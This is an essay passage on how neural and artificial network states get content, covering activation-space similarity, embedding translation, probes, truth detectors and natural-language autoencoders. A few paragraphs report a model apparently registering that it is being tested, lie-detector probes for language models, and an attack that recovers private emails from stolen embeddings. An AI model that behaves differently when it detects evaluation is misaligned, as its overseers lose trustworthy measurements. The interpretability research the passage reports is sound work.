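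Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they compare a model with a brain. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) point out that it is hard to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Their method also compares patterns of similarity, so it doesn't need to pair them. It has since produced contradictory findings, especially about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that these contradictions could come from mistaken conclusions about mechanisms. If ripeness and redness always go together, as in the earlier apple example, the distances between activation patterns will be very similar in a network that sorts by ripeness and one that sorts by redness. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing measures of similarity and no agreement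 on what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

### Similar brain states or similar meanings?

Churchland welcomed the colour networks in 1998 as "a decisive answer" to the challenge about different state spaces. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is a neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that a thinker takes things to have. A method for matching points across neural spaces explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to explaining how a valve and a transistor can both be amplifiers, and thought it had nothing in particular to do with meaning.

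They add that a pattern of activity might make one animal flee, while the same pattern in the same neurons might not have that effect in a bigger brain. Its effect depends on which other neurons receive the signals.

Churchland answers that his measure depends on almost none of the brain's physical properties. Two people could have the same arrangement of prototype points even if they differed in every synapse and in their number of neurons, and an electronic system could have it too. He agrees that he must justify calling this arrangement semantic, and he tries to do so by pointing to what a network learns.

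Churchland's main example is a network that Cottrell trained to recognize faces. It still identified a woman called Mary in a photograph with a grey bar over a fifth of her face. Its hidden activity corresponded to a complete face, with roughly the right eyes in place of the bar. The regions of activation space for male and female faces didn't overlap, and faces that looked alike had neighbouring points. Churchland concludes that this arrangement contains general information about faces, which the network needs to recognize anyone.

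This answers the charge that he is only comparing brain states well, because the arrangement captures something about faces and affects what the network does with them. It doesn't fully answer the example of the fleeing animal. Two networks could have identical arrangements in one layer and use them for different purposes, so position leaves out part of what a state does. Translation covers that part because it follows a state's transitions.

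### Matching the points without labels

To compare two networks, Laakso and Cottrell paired the points that the same colour sample had caused. In 1998, Churchland had also relied on knowing what caused each point. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looked like cheating, since the theory was supposed to compare meanings without appealing to causes outside the network. Churchland concedes that he used this information but argues that he doesn't need it.

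His procedure treats the prototype points of each network as the corners of a solid. It lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, then turns one solid around that edge until the remaining corners meet. A mirror image has the same distances, so he must repeat the procedure with one solid reflected. In the instrument example, he can identify the corners without playing the networks any notes, because the trumpet must be the corner where the edges of length 0.3 and 0.4 meet, and the other two follow.

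Real networks rarely match perfectly, so Churchland also gives a measure of similarity. If AB is an edge of one solid and A′B′ is the paired edge of the other, then:

Similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

The two instrument networks score 1 when their instruments are paired correctly, and still score 0.90 when each network's tuba is paired with the other's violin. The measure is generous because two edges count as half different only when one is three times as long as the other. Churchland suggests that two conceptual frameworks are close to "mutually incommensurable" if no pairing scores above about one half, but very different arrangements could still score higher than that.

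Churchland also accepts that symmetrical arrangements can have several perfect matches. If the trumpet were equally far from the tuba and the violin, the tuba and violin could swap places without changing any distance. He compares this to a drawing of a bearded man that looks the same upside down, because the beard and the hair swap places. He expects such symmetry to be extremely rare in networks with many connections.

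Calvo Garzon argues against Churchland that the notion of similarity available to a connectionist still allows several translations between two networks. That would extend Quine's problem of rival translations from languages to activation spaces. The network with the doubled unit shows one way this could happen without any symmetry. Its distances are 0.6 between trumpet and tuba, 0.4 between trumpet and violin, and about 0.72 between tuba and violin. When these are compared with the original network's distances, the correct pairing gives a correlation of only 0.37, while pairing the tuba with the violin gives 0.99. An investigator without labels would therefore choose the wrong translation, even though both networks behave identically.

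With only three points, it is unusually easy for an incorrect pairing to fit well. This is much less likely with hundreds of points in an irregular arrangement. But in a network that keeps five colours in five similar clusters, swapping two whole clusters might barely worsen the fit.

### Maps and their territories

Churchland holds that a conceptual framework portrays the world and may do so quite inaccurately. His 2012 book *Plato's Camera* develops this view by comparing conceptual frameworks to maps. Townsend (2023) describes the general idea behind such theories as a systematic correspondence between how representations relate to one another and how the domain they represent is organized.

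Reliable indication plays a much smaller part in this theory than in the Churchlands' 1983 paper, which used the thermometer as a model for how neural states get their content. In 2007, Churchland places the mercury in a thermometer and the needle of a voltmeter at a "trivial level" of cognition. The heat-sensitive cells of a snake, taken alone, would presumably belong at this level too. Above it, he proposes the principle "No Representation Without at least Some Comprehension" and says that any system more advanced than an earthworm needs a network of information about its surroundings.

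He argues that reliable responses to most things depend on knowledge. A child learns to recognize socks, but no law of nature connects socks directly with anything in her brain. She has to tell them apart from slippers, mittens, tea cosies and hand puppets, in poor light and in heaps of laundry. She can do this only because she has learned many partial clues and how they fit together. The structure of her activation space makes her "sock" state a reliable sign of socks.

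Indication still has a place in this account. Encounters with the world shape the space during learning. Afterwards, sensory input activates a particular point in the space, like marking one's current position on a map. The ability to respond reliably is also one of the main benefits of having the map. But Churchland denies that these causal connections settle whether two states have the same meaning.

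The argument about socks shows that a complex creature couldn't have reliable states without background knowledge, but not that this knowledge is part of what the states mean. A defender of Fodor could say that the child's knowledge keeps her "sock" state connected to socks, as a mechanic keeps a fuel gauge connected to the petrol, and that the connection alone gives the state its content.

On the map theory, it is also hard to determine what a map represents. A triangle with sides of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 matches three instruments, but it would match three towns 3, 4 and 5 miles apart equally well. More points rule out more coincidences, but we can make almost any structure fit if we may choose any relations among the things we match it to. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. To exclude the towns, we have to cite the facts that the network learned from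 recordings of instruments and that a tuba moves it to one of the points.

Churchland also needs a causal connection to explain how a portrayal can be inaccurate, even if the connection doesn't supply all of the portrayal's content. A map that puts a town's church on the wrong side of the river is inaccurate only if it is a map of that town, since it might be a perfect map of another one.

### Translating between text models

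A text embedding model turns a piece of text into an activation vector, often with 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Vectors from different models are usually incompatible. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests matching without labels on this much harder problem. It presents vec2vec, a system that translates vectors from one model's space into another's without any examples of the same text in both.

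They gave it a million vectors from each of two models, made from different texts, and trained it to convert both sets into a shared space and out again. During training, the system had to meet several demands:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return almost unchanged.
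- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors.

To test a translator, Jha and colleagues took a text left out of its training data, translated the first model's vector for that text into the second model's space, and ranked 8,192 vectors in that space by how close they were to the result. Ideally, the second model's own vector for the text ranks first. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. All the translators in the table were trained on questions and answers based on Wikipedia.

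| Translation | Test texts | Correct vector came first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and answers | 99% | 1.2 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Questions and answers | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| Granite to CLIP | Questions and answers | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and answers | 0% | 3,233 |

Translation to and from CLIP, a model that learned partly from images, was mostly poor. Some of the best scores are less informative than they look, because GTE and another model, Stella, have the same underlying architecture and their vectors match perfectly even without translation. The results for Granite and GTR are more informative, because their vectors match no better than chance without translation.

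The method needs a lot of data. In one test, the correct vector came first 81% of the time when the translator had 50,000 vectors from the first model, but only 1% of the time when it had 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, which include rotations like the one between the two instrument networks.

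These results support Churchland on an important point. For at least some pairs of text models, a system without labels can find the right match between activation spaces nearly every time. If rich activation spaces usually had several equally good matches, it would often settle on a wrong one. Jha and colleagues take this success as strong evidence that text models converge on a single universal structure, but the failures with medical records and CLIP make that conclusion seem too broad.

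The models had all learned from text that people wrote, so the shared structure may reflect how people use words as much as it reflects the world. Even if one model's vector for a sentence about rabbits is correctly matched to another model's vector for the same sentence, the match does not settle Quine's question of whether either vector is about rabbits or stages of rabbits.

### Does position give a state its content?

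Jha and colleagues wanted to show that someone who steals a database of vectors could recover private information from it. For some pairs of models, they extracted information about up to 80% of a set of emails. The thief in their scenario lacks the model that produced the stolen vectors but can run any text through another model. The thief therefore knows which texts correspond to which points in the second model's space, and can use this knowledge to interpret the stolen vectors once they are translated into that space. If the thief had only two sets of vectors and no known texts, even a perfect match between the spaces would not reveal what any of the emails were about.

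Likewise, in the instrument example, comparing the two triangles tells us that a point in one network corresponds to a point in the other. To learn that the point means "tuba", we have to calibrate one of the networks by playing it a tuba, or interpret one of its points in some other way. Position in activation space is therefore a new way to compare the contents of two systems, but it doesn't assign content by itself.

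Treating content as position in activation space combines elements of the two older methods, translation and calibration. It identifies a state by its place in a pattern, as translation does, but the pattern consists of distances rather than inferences. It also needs causes outside the system to connect that pattern with a particular part of the world, as calibration does. Churchland gives causes a smaller role than this, but his account of learning already includes them.

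Combining calibration with distances can match more points than calibration alone. If two spaces have exactly the same distances, matching three points that don't lie on a line is enough to match every point in a plane. In a space with *n* dimensions, it takes *n* + 1 suitably placed points. If two of the colour networks with three hidden units agreed perfectly, an investigator could match four samples and work out the rest of the 627 from their distances to those four. The networks agreed only approximately, so she would have to check some of the other matches too.

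Position can also give content to states that calibration can't interpret because they don't indicate anything. A "unicorn" state, for instance, might lie close to the states for "horse" and "animal with a horn", which investigators can calibrate. The unicorn state's content is only as definite as the distances that fix it.

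## What probes and verbal descriptions assign to artificial networks

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. Each of its layers has an activation vector for every token. Researchers can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and overwrite any of these vectors, none of which they can do with a snake. They now assign content to the vectors mainly by using probes to look for calibrational content, or by describing a vector in English, which assigns something closer to translational content.

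### Training a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen feature from a layer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer registers that a text is in Spanish. She runs thousands of texts through the model, some of them Spanish, and records an activation vector for each. The probe has one weight per unit and a constant *b*. For a vector (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) it computes a score:

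*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The probe then converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until Spanish texts get high probabilities and other texts get low ones. Finally, she tests the probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

This is calibration by machine, in which the state is any vector with a score above zero, the feature is being in Spanish, and the test results go in the same kind of table as the snake's responses. The snake's table also shows why accuracy can mislead. Its cells responded correctly at 9,892 of 10,000 moments, or 98.9%, but cells that never fired would have been correct at 98% of them.

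A probe's high accuracy shows that the vectors carry information about the feature in a form that a weighted sum can extract, at least for texts like those in the test. Researchers have a reason to keep probes simple, because a powerful classifier might compute the answer from material the model had never processed.

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were poor at detecting whether a square held a black or a white tile, although more complex probes did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes could detect this difference very accurately.

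### Changing an activation

A network can carry information that it never uses. In the small network from the background section, the output unit has weights of 1, 0 and −1 from the three hidden units. Hidden unit 2 has an activity of 0.2 for input A and 0.05 for input B, so a probe could distinguish the two inputs from that unit alone. But because its weight to the output is zero, lowering its activity from 0.2 to 0.05 while the network processes A leaves the output at 0.5. Lowering unit 1 from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the output to 0.45.

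*Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains. To test for use, a researcher therefore has to change the activation and see what happens. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes such a test on a network that plays Othello. The experimenters changed the pattern that went with a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white tile, and the network then chose moves that suited a white tile there.

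If changing a pattern alters the output as expected, the pattern matters to the output, but the researcher may still have given it the wrong label. For example, the labels "white tile" and "opponent's tile" may predict the same moves on a given turn. A failed change is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding brought these tests together in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Her question, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) summarize it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, is when a probe has found a model's internal representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular. She proposes three criteria:

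- Information: the pattern of activations bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task in question.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

Probes test whether a network's states carry certain information, and interventions test whether the network uses it. The third criterion responds to the disjunction problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies criteria of this kind to a small network that compares two pairs of faces. The network should answer "yes" if both pairs match in expression or if neither does. One part computes whether the second pair matches. In a faulty version, this part treats two different expressions as the same, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the part misrepresents the faces, because this helps explain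 the mistake.

Other philosophers accept the use criterion but dispute other parts of Harding's account. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her attributions less general, since a pattern might represent a property during one task but not during another. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representing something doesn't by itself explain success and misrepresenting it doesn't by itself explain failure. Chalmers regards this third criterion as a test that any theory of content should pass, not as something that gives a state its content. That seems right, because to say that the face network made an error, we must already have decided that the faulty part is about expressions, and the evidence for this came from information and use.

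### Probes for truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The statements covered topics such as cities, animals and companies. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this approach the same year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A classifier that detects truth should accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Paris is not the capital of France", but classifiers that had done well on plain statements did badly on negated ones.

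A toy two-unit case shows how this can happen. Activations in language models can be negative. A positive score counts as "true".

| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False, plain | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |

Both probes classify every plain statement correctly, so training on those alone gives no reason to prefer either. But the probe with weights 0.2 and 0.8 gets every negated statement wrong, because the feature it detects coincides with truth only in sentences without "not".

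In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported an arrangement much like this in several language models. One direction in activation space separated true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, while another reversed under negation. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence could find the first direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent direction for truth, but that more capable models tend to have a clearer one, especially where negation is involved. Part of the failure in 2023 therefore came from the choice of training sentences, so it doesn't show that the models had no state that tracks truth.

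Better training sentences haven't fully removed the difficulty. Two remaining obstacles are role-play failures and spurious correlations, both named in the subtitle of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). A model playing a liar produces false sentences without any change in what it would otherwise treat as true, so a detector has to distinguish what the model says from what it treats as true.

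Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for more than Harding does before saying that a probe has found a belief. Besides accuracy and use, they require coherence, so that a model doesn't treat a sentence and its negation as both true, and uniformity across subjects. They point out that these two requirements have no counterpart for properties like grammatical number. This is because coherence concerns how states fit together logically, which, in the older vocabulary, is what a translator checks. A researcher probing for truth starts with calibration, but has to do some translation as well to call the result a belief.

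### Turning an activation into English

Each probe answers one question, which somebody has to think of in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method without this restriction. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into some restricted code. In this case the code is English text. The method works like this:

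1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads some text. The researchers take an activation vector from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer, and adjusts the reconstructor, so that the new vector comes closer to the original.

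When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given a vector from the middle of the network in place of a word. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Anthropic's model Claude, of the text the target had just read. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Without these measures, the descriptions could stop being readable English, because any code that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector would earn the same reward.

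To score the round trip, they compare the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average vector:

Fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from original to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from original to mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. If the originals lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, and the reconstructions lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the score is 0.7. The method scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so the final reconstructions from English still fail to recover between a fifth and two fifths of the variance.

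Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked some descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the line break, before the model began the next line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

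The descriptions also contain false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that one description of this same couplet wrongly said the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". The mistakes often fit the text's theme. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur from one token to the next are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single details. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of verifiably false claims about the input doesn't fall during training, even though the reconstructions improve.

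In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies a vector, but not that the description is true. Similarly, a library shelf mark picks out one book without describing its plot. If the verbalizer tends to write about white jackets when the vector comes from silly verse, the reconstructor can learn to recover the vector from mentions of white jackets, whether or not the verse contains any.

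Their argument is strongest where nobody can check a description against the text. In one of Anthropic's studies, descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Making the test material more realistic lowered the figure. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that registered artificial wording or the layout of a benchmark would vary in the same way. The experiments don't show whether the state's content is "this is a test" or "this looks like benchmark text".

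*How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an absurd description false. If the text is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is very unlikely to explain what the network is computing, but it could. This caution may be excessive for claims about the input, which anyone can check, but it's reasonable for claims about the computation.

These descriptions are only partly translations, because the autoencoder is trained on one vector at a time, without regard to what that vector leads to. The rhyme experiment comes closer to translation, because changing the sentence changes the behaviour in the way we would expect from the new sentence.

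Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a different method to describe activations in English. They train a model to answer questions about another model's activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as which words come next or what instructions the other model received. This method is closer to calibration because the training relies on checkable facts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can supply known answers for only a narrow range of questions, and have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to the rest.

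### Chalmers on attitudes to propositions

A perfect list of the concepts active in a model would still leave out which propositions the model represents and what attitudes it takes to them. Chalmers notes that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It could also have either proposition as a goal, believe it, or suppose it for the sake of argument. He therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which explains a system by its attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the attitudes that matter. For a chess program, a log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

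Chalmers's project sounds like the folk psychology that Paul Churchland wanted to replace, but Chalmers gives up much of what Churchland attacked. The project requires no inner code, so someone could accept it and still deny that anything in the network resembles a sentence. Chalmers is also willing to replace belief and desire with more precise categories, and he extends the idea to map-like states and even to thermostats, which can represent one temperature and aim at another.

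Chalmers divides most theories of content by whether they rely on information, which concerns a state's causes, or on use, which concerns its effects. Calibration belongs with information, and inferential role is one kind of use. The table shows where the content assignments come from in each of the four methods he assesses. The entry for sparse autoencoders draws on his description of how researchers label the autoencoders' units.

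| Method | What the researcher does | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Disrupts part of the input, then restores activations until the original answer returns | Use, almost entirely |
| Probing | Trains a classifier on inputs with known labels | Information, sometimes with a check on use |
| Sparse autoencoders | Breaks activations into many units, of which few are active at once, and labels each by the inputs that activate it | Mainly information, with use as a check |
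| Chain of thought | Reads the steps that a model writes before its answer | The public meaning of the words, if they reflect the model's reasoning |

Causal tracing gives a clear example of how a test of use can go wrong. Researchers edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change spread to related outputs, and the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would give both answers. The edited state plays only part of the role that the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" plays for us, so a translator should treat the two as an imperfect match at best.

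Researchers used sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Amplifying the unit made the model talk about the bridge obsessively, so the information the unit carried matched how the model used it. But other bridges could also activate the unit, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept, not a proposition. Chalmers thinks there are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit.

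Chalmers finds a more promising approach in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The model links a name to a country by giving their two vectors matching values in a special part of activation space. This resembles Smolensky's method of binding items to roles, though nobody designed it into the model. The approach still covers only a few kinds of fact, and none of the methods can yet separate goals from beliefs in general. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

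### Words that a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for every token in the model's vocabulary. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either at once or later in the text. They measure this for each layer by averaging over a thousand prompts:

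*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

*J* is a table of slopes that shows how much each unit of the last layer changes for a small change in each unit of the layer under study. The model's output weights then convert changes in the last layer into changes in token scores. If the output unit of the small network stood for the word "yes", the direction for "yes" would be (1, 0, −1), as long as the output was above zero. Unit 2 would then have no effect on the lens's reading for "yes", however much a probe could read from it.

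A vector is "verbalizable" if it disposes the model, across many contexts, to produce a certain word when the occasion arises, even if the model doesn't produce it in the case at hand. This is close to Paul Churchland's subjective intentionality, except that the disposition is to produce a word rather than make a judgement.

When a prompt ends "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" can be read from the model's middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials with a smaller model and 70% with each of two larger ones.

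They also replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. A part that can combine with many others would behave this way. Across trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the intervention was twice as strong. Failures were more common where the original word had been only weakly present.

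Another experiment bears directly on the dispute about Harding's criteria. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" showed up in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then replaced it with "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. A probe would have found "Spanish" in every case, but the model used that state in only some of them. Harding's decision to tie representation to a task therefore looks sensible, because although it makes the criteria less general, it reflects how the network works.

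These results are partial evidence for an inner code. They show items that correspond to words, keep their identity from one use to another, and affect a chain of reasoning, but they don't show grammar. The lens returns a ranked list, and Gurnee and colleagues say that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the concepts are bound together. The model may well track these bindings, since it can answer questions about who did what, but finding out how would take something like Feng's binding probe.

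The same study also gives the Churchlands some support. The part of the activations that the lens can translate into words never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. When the researchers split the vector for a concept in two, the verbalizable part carried about 6 or 7% of its variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. Variance is a poor measure of how many contents a vector has, and the lens misses concepts without a one-token name. Still, most of what goes on in these networks seems to have no ready translation into words, even though many of them output only words.

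### When the environment is text

Unlike a snake, which encounters mice and stones, a network that learned only from text encounters sentences about them. An investigator calibrates its "spider" state by presenting text, so the state might indicate the word "spider", any passage about spiders, or spiders themselves. This is the problem of distance again, with language as the state's nearest cause.

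Chalmers asks whether the attitudes of language models are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question tricky. He thinks the models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that their words arguably inherit meaning from the people who wrote their training text, through a causal link like the one between Block and Aristotle.

The complication also affects truth probes. A model that has only read about Paris can't visit it, so a state that seems to track truth may track what most writers accept. If truth and general acceptance agree on 95% of the test statements, a probe that detects only acceptance would still score 95% as a truth detector. To separate the two, researchers need statements that are widely believed but false, just as the experimenter with the apples needed fruit that was ripe but green. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton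 and Owain Evans collected questions that many people get wrong.

The verbalizer's training also blurs the line between calibrational and translational content. Because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries of the text given to the target model, many of its descriptions are about that input. A researcher who compares them with the text is calibrating, even though the result looks like a translation. Only the claims about what the model is planning or assuming have to be justified by the state's role in the network.

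Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their models may favour word-like states because both the input and the output consist of tokens, which makes a format aligned with the vocabulary convenient. They predict that models that can produce images might develop a visual counterpart. If they are right, the word-like states reflect the network's environment, so finding them in a language model is weak evidence that a brain has them too.

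The Othello network is an exception to the worry about text. It was given only lists of moves, never a picture of the board, yet probes recovered the board position from its activations, and changing those activations changed its play. However, the rules of Othello determine the whole board from the list of moves, so the input left out nothing about the position, whereas text about spiders leaves out a great deal about them.
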